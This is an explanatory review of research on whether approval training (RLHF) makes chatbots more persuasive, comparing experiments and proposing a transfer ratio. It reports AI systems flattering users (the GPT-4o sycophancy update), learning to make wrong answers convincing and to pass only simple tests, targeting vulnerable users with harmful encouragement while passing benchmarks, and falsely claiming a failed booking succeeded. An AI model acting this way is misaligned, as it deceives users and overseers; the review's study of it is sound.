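# Experimental designs that could settle whether approval training transfers to persuasion

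## Approval training and why it might or might not teach persuasion

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Approval training is the part of their training that rewards them for answers people rate highly just after reading them. Engineers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was central to ChatGPT's success after its release in 2022.

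Researchers disagree about whether approval training makes a chatbot better at changing what people believe. Some expect it to, because answers that please readers often sound convincing. Others expect it to teach the chatbot mainly to agree with people, which rarely changes their minds. No published experiment has isolated the effect.

### From ratings to a trained model

A chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that developers have pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. A base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version names George W. Bush and then continues with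 executive orders, gambling law and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also been through later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. The network still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of questions followed by good answers, so the model learns to respond like an assistant. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating text. It writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score answers to a mathematics problem by checking the result. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, so developers rely on human judgment for those.

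Lambert illustrates a difference in style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges that the situation is stressful and the reaction normal, then suggests a single run-through, one or two points to get across, and rest. A rater who picks the warm reply produces a preference pair, which is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The two replies give nearly the same advice, so the choice is mostly evidence that the rater prefers the warm tone.

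People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore collect many such pairs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The widely used Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to choices:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split among raters. A one-point lead for A predicts that 73% of them choose it, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Developers fit the reward model so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. They add a penalty if the chatbot drifts far from the model they started with, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing hard against it tends to exploit its flaws.

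Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write out the ideal result of this procedure. If the starting model gives answer y with probability π₀(y), the trained model gives it with probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where β is the strength of the optimization and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model gives the blunt and the warm reply equally often, and the warm one scores a point higher, then training at β = 1 raises the warm reply from 50% to 73%, and at β = 2 to 88%.

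A theorem about side effects follows. Take any bounded feature g of an answer, such as its politeness or its agreement with the user. Training changes the average of g by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

with the covariance taken over the answers that the starting model already gives. A feature that goes along with high reward becomes more common, whether or not anybody wanted it. Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to agreement with false beliefs, but an answer's power to shift a reader's attitude is a bounded feature too. In the ideal case, then, approval training makes a model's everyday answers more persuasive exactly when its more persuasive answers also tend to earn more approval. Much of the dispute about transfer, meaning a gain in persuasion from training that never rewarded belief change, is a dispute about the sign of that covariance. The theorem does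 not cover everything: real training only approximates the ideal, and a network may carry habits from ordinary questions over to settings where somebody instructs it to persuade.

### Whose approval

The covariance depends on who does the rating. Developers have mostly used paid annotators. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes them as typically crowdworkers whom the companies screen and instruct. They still disagree a good deal. The agreement rate was 76% among annotators whom OpenAI had selected for agreement and 63% among Anthropic's. Ratings also come from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer or choose between two replies that ChatGPT shows side by side. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says user feedback appeals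 to companies because it is free, tracks the satisfaction that keeps people on the platform, and could help tailor answers to each user.

Users rate answers to their own questions and often want to hear that they were right, whereas annotators usually rate answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the reward will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers than when independent raters do.

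The best-known case in a production model involves user feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and by 28 April it had begun to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term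 feedback.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. Shapira and colleagues define it more narrowly as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, which makes it easier to count. The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that optimizing for users' approval can push a deployed model toward sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's memory of past chats, and called its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode provides no evidence about persuasion, because OpenAI reported no measurement of whether anyone's beliefs had changed.

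### Persuasion as a measured change

*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any change an AI system makes to what its users believe. In ordinary speech, persuasion also implies a persuader who wants something, but the paper drops that requirement because a chatbot can change a mind that nobody set out to change. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measures persuasion only as the difference between a person's position before and after reading a text, and excludes how convincing the person found it. This exclusion is essential here because a rating of convincingness is itself a kind of approval, so an experiment that used it as the outcome would come close to measuring the training reward a second time.

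*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used what has become the usual design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated the stance again. They were randomly assigned to talk either with a persuader or, in the control group, with a chatbot on a neutral topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their later ratings that is too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation. That difference, in percentage points (pp), is the persuasive effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines it the same way. In the 2026 study, elite competitive debaters with paid preparation and cash bonuses moved people by 8.3 pp, and AI systems moved them by 4.6 pp more than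 the debaters did.

### Why approval might teach persuasion

Raters often cannot check what they read, so they judge partly by how it sounds. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one because the confident one seems better and more complete, and that the reward model learns this preference. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, warn that models may in this way get better at convincing people that the models are right when they are wrong. Lodoen and Orchard go further, arguing that RLHF "enhances the persuasive capacity" of language models. Their argument is rhetorical. They say readers take fluent, human-sounding text with no visible author to be neutral, and so lower their guard. They did not measure this effect, and accepting an answer as correct is different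 from giving up a political opinion.

Approval training could teach some persuasion if raters reward long, comprehensive answers. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The advantage seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly. Raters who prefer comprehensive answers would therefore reward what makes the AI persuasive, even though they don't have persuasion in mind.

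A model that has learned what people like may also have learned something about how to influence them. Williams and colleagues come closest to demonstrating this. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying cigarettes, and those who took it had a good experience and gave warmer feedback later in the conversation. The trained model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the step. In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and to behave appropriately with everyone else. Approval training can evidently teach a model to steer users when doing so earns better feedback. But the researchers built that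 reward into the simulation, and they concede that the first setting is unrealistic.

### Why it might not

The easiest way to win approval is to agree. In the same study by Williams and colleagues, users' political questions revealed their opinions, and the model learned to endorse those opinions however extreme they were. A model trained this way has no incentive to learn how to change anyone's mind. Barnes predicted in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that systems trained on naive customer feedback would tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing beliefs. Barnes still takes the risk of AI persuasion seriously, because a developer who wanted a persuasive system could get feedback cheaply by paying people to chat and then report their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to this in 2025, when they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations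 to predict belief change, which an approval reward does not measure.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of many replies then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. On most questions with a known answer, then, the reward favoured correcting the user, which is a modest form of persuasion. Contested political opinions have no known answer, so the reward could well favour agreement more often there.

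Agreement may also harden the beliefs a person already holds, and experiments on sycophancy have begun to measure whether it does. A person who moves from 70 to 80 on the scale has changed their attitude, but this is hardly the kind of change that worries people who fear AI propaganda.

A different objection is that ratings may reward accuracy. Burtell and Woodside noted in 2023 that GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, had risen from about 29% to 59% after RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the reading-comprehension task that Wen and colleagues had used. In the original code, the reward model never received the story being asked about, and the chatbot received so little of it that 86 to 88% of the examples were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues gave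 both the full story and used a newer model, training against a reward model of general human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that it shows up much in ordinary training on annotators' ratings, which they distinguish sharply from training on users' clicks.

However, accuracy is weak evidence against transfer, because a model that knows more and explains it well may be more persuasive, at least when the facts support its position. If the accuracy argument holds, it rules out only a gain in the ability to persuade people of falsehoods.

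These accounts predict different results. If approval training teaches convincing speech, a model that has had it should move people further toward an assigned stance than an otherwise identical model without it, whether or not the stance is well supported. If it teaches accuracy, this gain should shrink when the evidence for the stance is poor. If it teaches agreement, the gain should be small for any assigned stance, but in free conversation people should move further toward what they already believed.

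## What existing experiments show and what they leave open

To tell these predictions apart, researchers would have to train several copies of one saved model, varying only whether the training rewards approval. They would then have to measure how far each copy moves real people's attitudes, both immediately and some time later. They would also need several training runs with the approval reward and several without it, because repeating a run with a different random seed can produce a model that behaves somewhat differently. Each of the published experiments does part of this.

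### Convincing people that an answer is correct

The best-known evidence that approval training teaches models to speak convincingly comes from Wen and colleagues, who had people judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the question-answering task, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between the right answer to a question and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The starting model was Llama-2-7B, a small open model they had already fine-tuned to imitate existing answers and arguments.

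They trained this model against two reward models. The general one was trained on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompt and pick the better one. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about passages like these. The other task was competition programming, for which the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that evaluators tend to check a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small programming model, for passing the two simplest tests.

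The evaluators were 35 experienced readers from the freelancing site Upwork and 10 students who knew Python. They did not know which model had written an answer, and they earned more for judging correctly. The readers had three minutes to decide and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
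|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences (questions) | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Judgments of arguments (questions) | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Two simplest tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons, so most of the extra approval did not come from more correct answers. The last column is the fairest measure of how convincing the errors were, because it covers only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

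Carelessness does not explain the evaluators' higher error rate after training. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The increase was also widespread, affecting between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the comparison. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or wandered off the point. After training, they were more coherent, and evaluators found the invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote.

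The paper's appendix includes another comparison that is especially useful for designing a transfer experiment. The researchers also trained a model with correctness as the reward. Its accuracy improved, and when it was wrong it misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that whether reinforcement learning makes a model misleading depends on the reward, which the researchers could not have established by comparing the trained model only with its untrained version.

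All of this is weaker evidence about ordinary approval training than it appears because, as Chandna and colleagues found, the question-answering code cut each story to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 could have read 4,096. They estimate that this left most questions unanswerable, based on GPT-4o's comparison of the full and shortened stories. The reward model received none of the story, so training could hardly reward correct choices, but it could reward arguments that sounded right. The model's choices fit this explanation. The checkpoint from before reinforcement learning already picked answer B 88.5% of the time, and in Chandna and colleagues' re-runs the trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of cases, whatever the question.

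The repair that raised accuracy changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model, Llama 3.1, on the shortened stories. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not repeat the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The text missing from the stories seems to explain why the model could not learn the task. It is less clear why Llama 2 also learned to game the reward, though other details of the original set-up may be responsible.

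The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the question-answering task with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. So nobody knows whether the errors that remain after the repaired training would convince people more than the untrained model's errors. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited the length of the programs, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to check. But in an earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect on programs.

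That version also includes a reply from the original team, which defends the shortened inputs as common in popular training software. The team says it deliberately did not give the reward model the story, because real people with limited time cannot check a long text either. The critics respond that the published paper mentioned neither choice.

Even if the critics are right, the human results are informative. Although the readers had the passage, a model whose training rewarded little except plausible argument still led them to accept more wrong answers. People who rate answers to political questions often have no answer key either, so approval training could also teach models to make wrong answers convincing there. This experiment offers little evidence about how often that happens in practice.

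Both the original study and the critique also concern correctness rather than attitudes. The readers gave a quick verdict on an unfamiliar passage about which they had no prior opinion. Any successful training on approval would raise approval, so only the errors that people accepted are evidence about their beliefs.

### Changing attitudes with differently trained models

The largest body of evidence on attitudes is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. It included three preregistered experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers instructed the models to argue for an assigned stance. The results therefore concern how well models persuade on request, and provide little evidence about how they affect people who just ask them questions.

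This study's results for two versions of GPT-4o are relevant to approval training. The August 2024 version moved people by 8.62 percentage points (pp) and the March 2025 version by 11.76 pp. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.50 pp. The two versions probably used the same amount of computation in pretraining, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to changes that OpenAI made later in training. The gap is larger than the 3.19 pp they estimate would be gained by pretraining a model with a hundred times as much computation.

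Approval training is part of those later stages, so the pair is suggestive. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. The newer version may have learned from different supervised examples or a different reward model, had more training on problems with checkable answers, or become more willing to argue one side when asked. Its replies may also be longer. Any of these changes could make a model more persuasive, and the newer version may even have had less approval training than the older one. That the two are equal in scale is also an outside estimate. With only one model on each side, the gap could partly reflect chance variation in one training run.

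The dates rule out the sycophantic update, with its reward for users' clicks, as an explanation. The newer version in this study dates from 27 March 2025, and that update came out in late April.

The same researchers ran a much cleaner comparison with their own reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted belief change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection left the persuading model unchanged, so it was not reinforcement learning. As a second method, the researchers fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. They tested two open models, the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, with each method alone, both together and neither.

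Choosing replies added 2.32 pp to a baseline of 7.3 pp, an increase of about a third. It took the small model from roughly 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the older GPT-4o. Imitation added 0.26 pp, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, choosing replies added only 0.63 pp to a baseline of 9.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, leaving less to choose from. The developers' own training may also have produced part of the gain already, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

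This shows how much persuasion a developer can gain by selecting for belief change. It also bears on the covariance that Shapira and colleagues derived, since it shows that a model's answers differ enough in persuasive effect for selection to matter. It does not show whether the more persuasive answers also earn more approval. Hackenburg and colleagues could have measured this by adding one condition, in which a reward model for approval picked from the same 12 replies. A follow-up after one month found that more than a third of the effect remained, but it was part of the first experiment and covered neither the reply selection nor the two versions of GPT-4o.

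In October 2026, Dalmiere and colleagues reported an experiment that compares successive training stages of a single small model. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that another developer had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text, so they first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then used supervised fine-tuning on arguments from a persuasion dataset that Anthropic had published. Finally, they applied identity preference optimization, which uses pairs of texts to make the model more likely to write the preferred one, without a separate reward model.

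The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. One group read neutral texts, three read texts from successive stages of the model, and one read texts from GPT-4. Each person read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, and rated their agreement before and after each text. The models tailored their texts to the reader's age, politics, values and other details.

| Source of the texts | Participants | Mean attitude change |
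|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Plus supervised persuasive training | 175 | 0.178 |
| Plus preference optimization | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Supervised persuasive training increased attitude change by d = 0.30, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Preference optimization added d = 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

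The preferences in this experiment were based on persuasion, not approval. Dalmiere and colleagues built each pair from two arguments for the same claim and marked as the winner the one that had shifted earlier readers' ratings further. The preference training was therefore a second round of direct training on persuasion, and its failure to help does not show that training on approval would also fail to make a model more persuasive. The second round also used the same dataset as the first, so the model may have had little more to learn.

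The null result is also imprecise. The reported means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the added effect of about −0.05 to +0.06. The gain from the supervised stage was 0.076, so preference optimization could have added an effect more than three quarters as large as that gain without the experiment detecting it. The researchers warn that they have not shown the two models to be equally persuasive.

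The measurements also call for caution. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and personal information about each reader. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, with no conversation, moved people by 6.1 percentage points. The studies used different countries, issues and scales, but the sharp contrast suggests that the newer experiment may not have been very sensitive. Its supplementary regression is also hard to reconcile with the raw results. For participants with a middling initial attitude, the regression puts preference optimization 0.121 below supervised training, whereas the raw average for preference optimization is slightly higher. Dalmiere and colleagues also trained only one model per stage, measured attitudes only immediately after reading, and did not preregister the study.

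Training a model to imitate persuasive examples did almost nothing in Hackenburg and colleagues' study but produced the clearest gain in Dalmiere and colleagues' study, while optimizing for measured persuasion showed the reverse pattern. This probably has more to do with the set-ups than with the methods in general. Hackenburg and colleagues had over 50,000 conversations from which to learn a reward, and their starting model could already hold a persuasive discussion. Dalmiere and colleagues began the persuasive stage with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which had more room to improve by imitation. Researchers testing approval training should therefore not assume that a method that works on one starting checkpoint will work on another.

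### Approval from simulated audiences

Reinforcement learning on approval needs fresh ratings of whatever the model currently writes. Collecting these ratings from real people is expensive, and it can be unethical if the model may learn, for example, to encourage drug use. Williams and colleagues gave both reasons for using language models to simulate users in their 2024 experiments.

Their most striking result, that the model targeted a vulnerable 2% of users, came from a setting in which users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. The background information on the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The researchers saw little sign that the targeting weakened as the vulnerable share shrank.

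The model that targeted the 2% scored the same as its starting model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, so those tests missed the targeting. The usual measure of persuasion, an average over all participants, could miss a similar effect. If approval training made a model move 2% of people by an extra 20 percentage points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, which would take a very large experiment to detect.

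Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. In a booking task, the chatbot's ticket-buying tool kept failing, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. After the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip. This is arguably closer to persuasion than the lie was, and the chatbot learned it from a reward that wasn't explicitly based on either behaviour.

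It is still unclear how far any of this applies to people. Williams and colleagues argued that a human study by Wen and colleagues, which appeared around the same time, made their simulation results more credible. That support now looks weaker after criticism from Micah Carroll, who co-led the simulation study, and others.

A later experiment came closer to political persuasion. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two texts and chose one. The models then learned to imitate the winning texts and, in one version, also to predict the audience's reasons.

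With this second version, Llama's campaign statements beat those of the untrained model in 54.9% of comparisons. An automated check flagged 6.4% of the statements as disinformation, up from 5.1%, even though the model had instructions to stay truthful. In social media posts, disinformation nearly tripled for Qwen, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but fell for Llama, from 7.8% to 5.5%, so simulated approval did not consistently increase disinformation.

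El and Zou also tested one set of texts on real people. Participants compared two descriptions of the same product and, in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy it. Chance would very rarely produce a margin that large, so a gain in simulated approval carried over to human approval. This does not show that the trained model changes more minds, because a person can prefer one of two texts when neither would have altered their decision, and El and Zou did not ask how much participants had wanted the product beforehand. They ran no such test for the campaign statements, where changes in belief matter more.

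Recent work on persuasion training also relies on simulated listeners. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) is interesting mainly for its design, which compares three training runs that differ only in their reward. Each run rewarded the model when a simulated listener finally agreed to a request, but the runs gave different weights to shifts in the listener's belief along the way. With no weight on belief, the best model won full agreement in 35.8% of 120 test conversations. A weight of 0.5 raised this to 52.5%, and a weight of 1 lowered it to 30.0%.

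The model with the highest weight shifted listeners' beliefs as far as the most successful model did, but the shift led to agreement much less often. Belief and outward agreement evidently don't always change together, even in a simulation, and small changes in the reward affect which of them a model achieves. Each setting was run only once, though, so part of the difference could come from the random seed. None of the three runs rewarded approval of the answers themselves.

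### Approval training on real people's ratings

The 2026 experiment that comes closest to filling the gap, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used real people for both training and testing. It started from an existing dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries had talked with language models and rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a separate profile for each person. Both were trained with variants of direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. Strictly speaking, this is not reinforcement learning, but it has the same goal of making highly rated answers more likely.

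Two years after the original ratings, 530 of the raters returned. Each talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which: the starting model, the two fine-tuned models, and a model whose prompt described the participant. The conversations covered a free topic, personal values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, and adding individual profiles improved little on the pooled ratings. The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, wrote longer responses, and did more to form a relationship with the user.

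Kirk and colleagues used approval training on ratings from real people, starting from a shared checkpoint, and then had real people discuss contested issues with the resulting models. They measured which model people preferred, how engaging they found it and what they would pay for it. They did not measure whether anyone's opinion on the issue had changed, so the experiment leaves open whether approval training transfers to persuasion.

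Every participant talked with all four models about the same topic at the same time, so adding an opinion question at the start and end could not have shown which model caused a shift. That format works well for comparing preferences, but an experiment on attitudes has to give each person a single model for each issue. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had also already been trained on human preferences by Meta, so the experiment compared some approval training with more of it. If the first round had already taught the model most of what approval training can teach about persuasion, a second round would show little effect.

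Kirk and colleagues also repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order overall as people did, but they predicted individual people's judgments poorly. They also chose different topics, were more influenced by a reply's position on the screen, and behaved unlike people over several turns of conversation. These differences matter for the experiments of Williams and colleagues and of El and Zou. A simulated audience may be good enough to show which models people will like on average. It is less reliable for predicting which people a model will sway or how a conversation will develop, and an experiment on persuasion depends on both.

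As of December 2026, no published experiment has used an approval reward, started its models from a known common point, and measured real attitude change in people. The table compares existing experiments on the features such a test would need. "Several training runs" means the researchers repeated the same training with different random seeds.

| Experiment | Shared starting checkpoint | Approval reward | Real attitude change | Delayed measurement | Several training runs |
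|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Yes for questions; simple tests for programs | No, judgments of correctness | No | None reported |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing replies | Yes | No, predicted belief change | Yes | No | No |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Yes, in successive stages | No, measured persuasion | Yes | No | No |
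| Williams and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from simulated users | No | No | None reported |
| El and Zou | Yes | Yes, from a simulated audience | No, choices between texts | No | None reported |
| *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* | Yes | No, simulated belief change and agreement | No, simulated only | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from real people | No, preferences and engagement | No | None reported |

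## Defining transfer so that a result can refute it

Either side of this dispute could claim almost any result as support unless both agree beforehand which models to compare, what instructions to give them, and how large a difference counts as "more persuasive."

### The transfer effect and the transfer ratio

Any further round of reinforcement learning may make replies longer or more fluent, whatever it rewards. The right comparison is therefore with models that had the same amount of training from the same starting checkpoint, but on another reward, such as one for correct answers. The transfer effect is then

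$$T = P_{\text{approval}} - P_{\text{comparison}}$$

where P is the average persuasive effect of the models trained on each reward. If approval-trained models move people 8.2 pp toward an assigned stance and the comparison models move them 7.3 pp, T is 0.9 pp.

The meaning of T depends on the comparison reward. Training for correctness may also make a model more persuasive by giving it better facts. If approval training and correctness training each added 2 pp, T would be zero even though approval training had made the model more persuasive. Testing the starting checkpoint as well would reveal that gain.

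It is hard to say whether 0.9 pp is a lot. The transfer ratio compares it with the gain from training directly on belief change:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{approval}} - P_{\text{comparison}}}{P_{\text{direct}} - P_{\text{comparison}}}$$

If directly trained models move people 9.6 pp, their gain is 2.3 pp and R is 0.9/2.3, or about 0.39. Approval training would then have produced about two fifths of the extra persuasion that direct training could. A 2.3 pp gain is realistic, since Hackenburg and colleagues gained close to that on open models by choosing replies. A ratio near 1 would mean that a developer seeking only approval had built a model nearly as persuasive as one trained directly to persuade. A negative ratio would mean that approval training had made the model less persuasive.

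The ratio becomes unstable when direct training achieves little. On commercial models, choosing replies changed the persuasive effect by −0.08 pp in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and by +0.80 pp in another. Dividing the same 0.9 pp by these numbers gives ratios of about −11 and 1.1. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, the second round of persuasion training added only d = 0.03. If approval training had added d = 0.06 there, the ratio would have been 2, which would suggest that approval training improves persuasion twice as much as persuasion training does, even though both gains could easily be noise.

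A small denominator also makes the ratio much less certain. Suppose each gain has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.4 pp, and both use the same comparison models. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio, gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.69 for gains of 0.9 and 2.3 pp. With gains of 0.31 and 0.8 pp, the ratio is still 0.39, but the interval runs from −7.4 to 2.8. Researchers should always report both gains, and add the ratio only if direct training clearly worked. If it did not, the experiment may have been unable to detect any effect of training, so finding no effect of approval training would mean little.

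### Ability and tendency

A model's ability is how well it persuades when someone tells it to, and its tendency is how far it shifts beliefs when nobody does. Ability matters most if a campaign or a government uses the model for propaganda. Tendency matters for everybody else who talks to it, because most people who ask a chatbot about a topic like tax policy do not tell it to change their mind.

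A model's persuasive effect when instructed to persuade and its effect in ordinary conversation can rise independently. Suppose the comparison models move people 7 percentage points when instructed and 1 point in ordinary conversation. If training taught a model to argue better but stay even-handed unless asked, the figures might become 9 and 1. If it taught the model to volunteer opinions but not to defend them any better, they might become 7 and 3. An experiment that always instructed its models to persuade would miss the second change.

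Some evidence suggests that training can make a model argue more often without being asked. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics. They then removed all mention of persuasion from its instructions and had it talk with simulated users who disagreed with a claim. After fine-tuning, the model tried to persuade the user on 59% of conspiracy claims, up from 23%, and on 72% of harmless matters of opinion, up from 59%. The rate hardly changed on controversial topics. However, the study trained the model on persuasion rather than approval, and it measured how often the model tried to persuade users, not whether they changed their minds.

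More attempts do not always change more minds. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a choice about public policy, money or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both conversation conditions, and in one they also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of replies containing such techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of these techniques "propensity", which sounds like tendency, but their experiment is about ability as defined here, because the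 model had a side to argue for in both conditions.

The largest study of what models do without any such goal is *Spontaneous Persuasion*, an audit by Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026). They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general curiosity into opening questions, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or venting. The model under test received either minimal instructions or an order to be as persuasive as possible, and another model checked its replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

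With minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 model replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique, logical appeal, appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human comments. But a rate of 99.96% has almost no room to rise. It is this high because the count treats reasoning and evidence as persuasion, so almost any helpful explanation would qualify. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not show that the message persuades.

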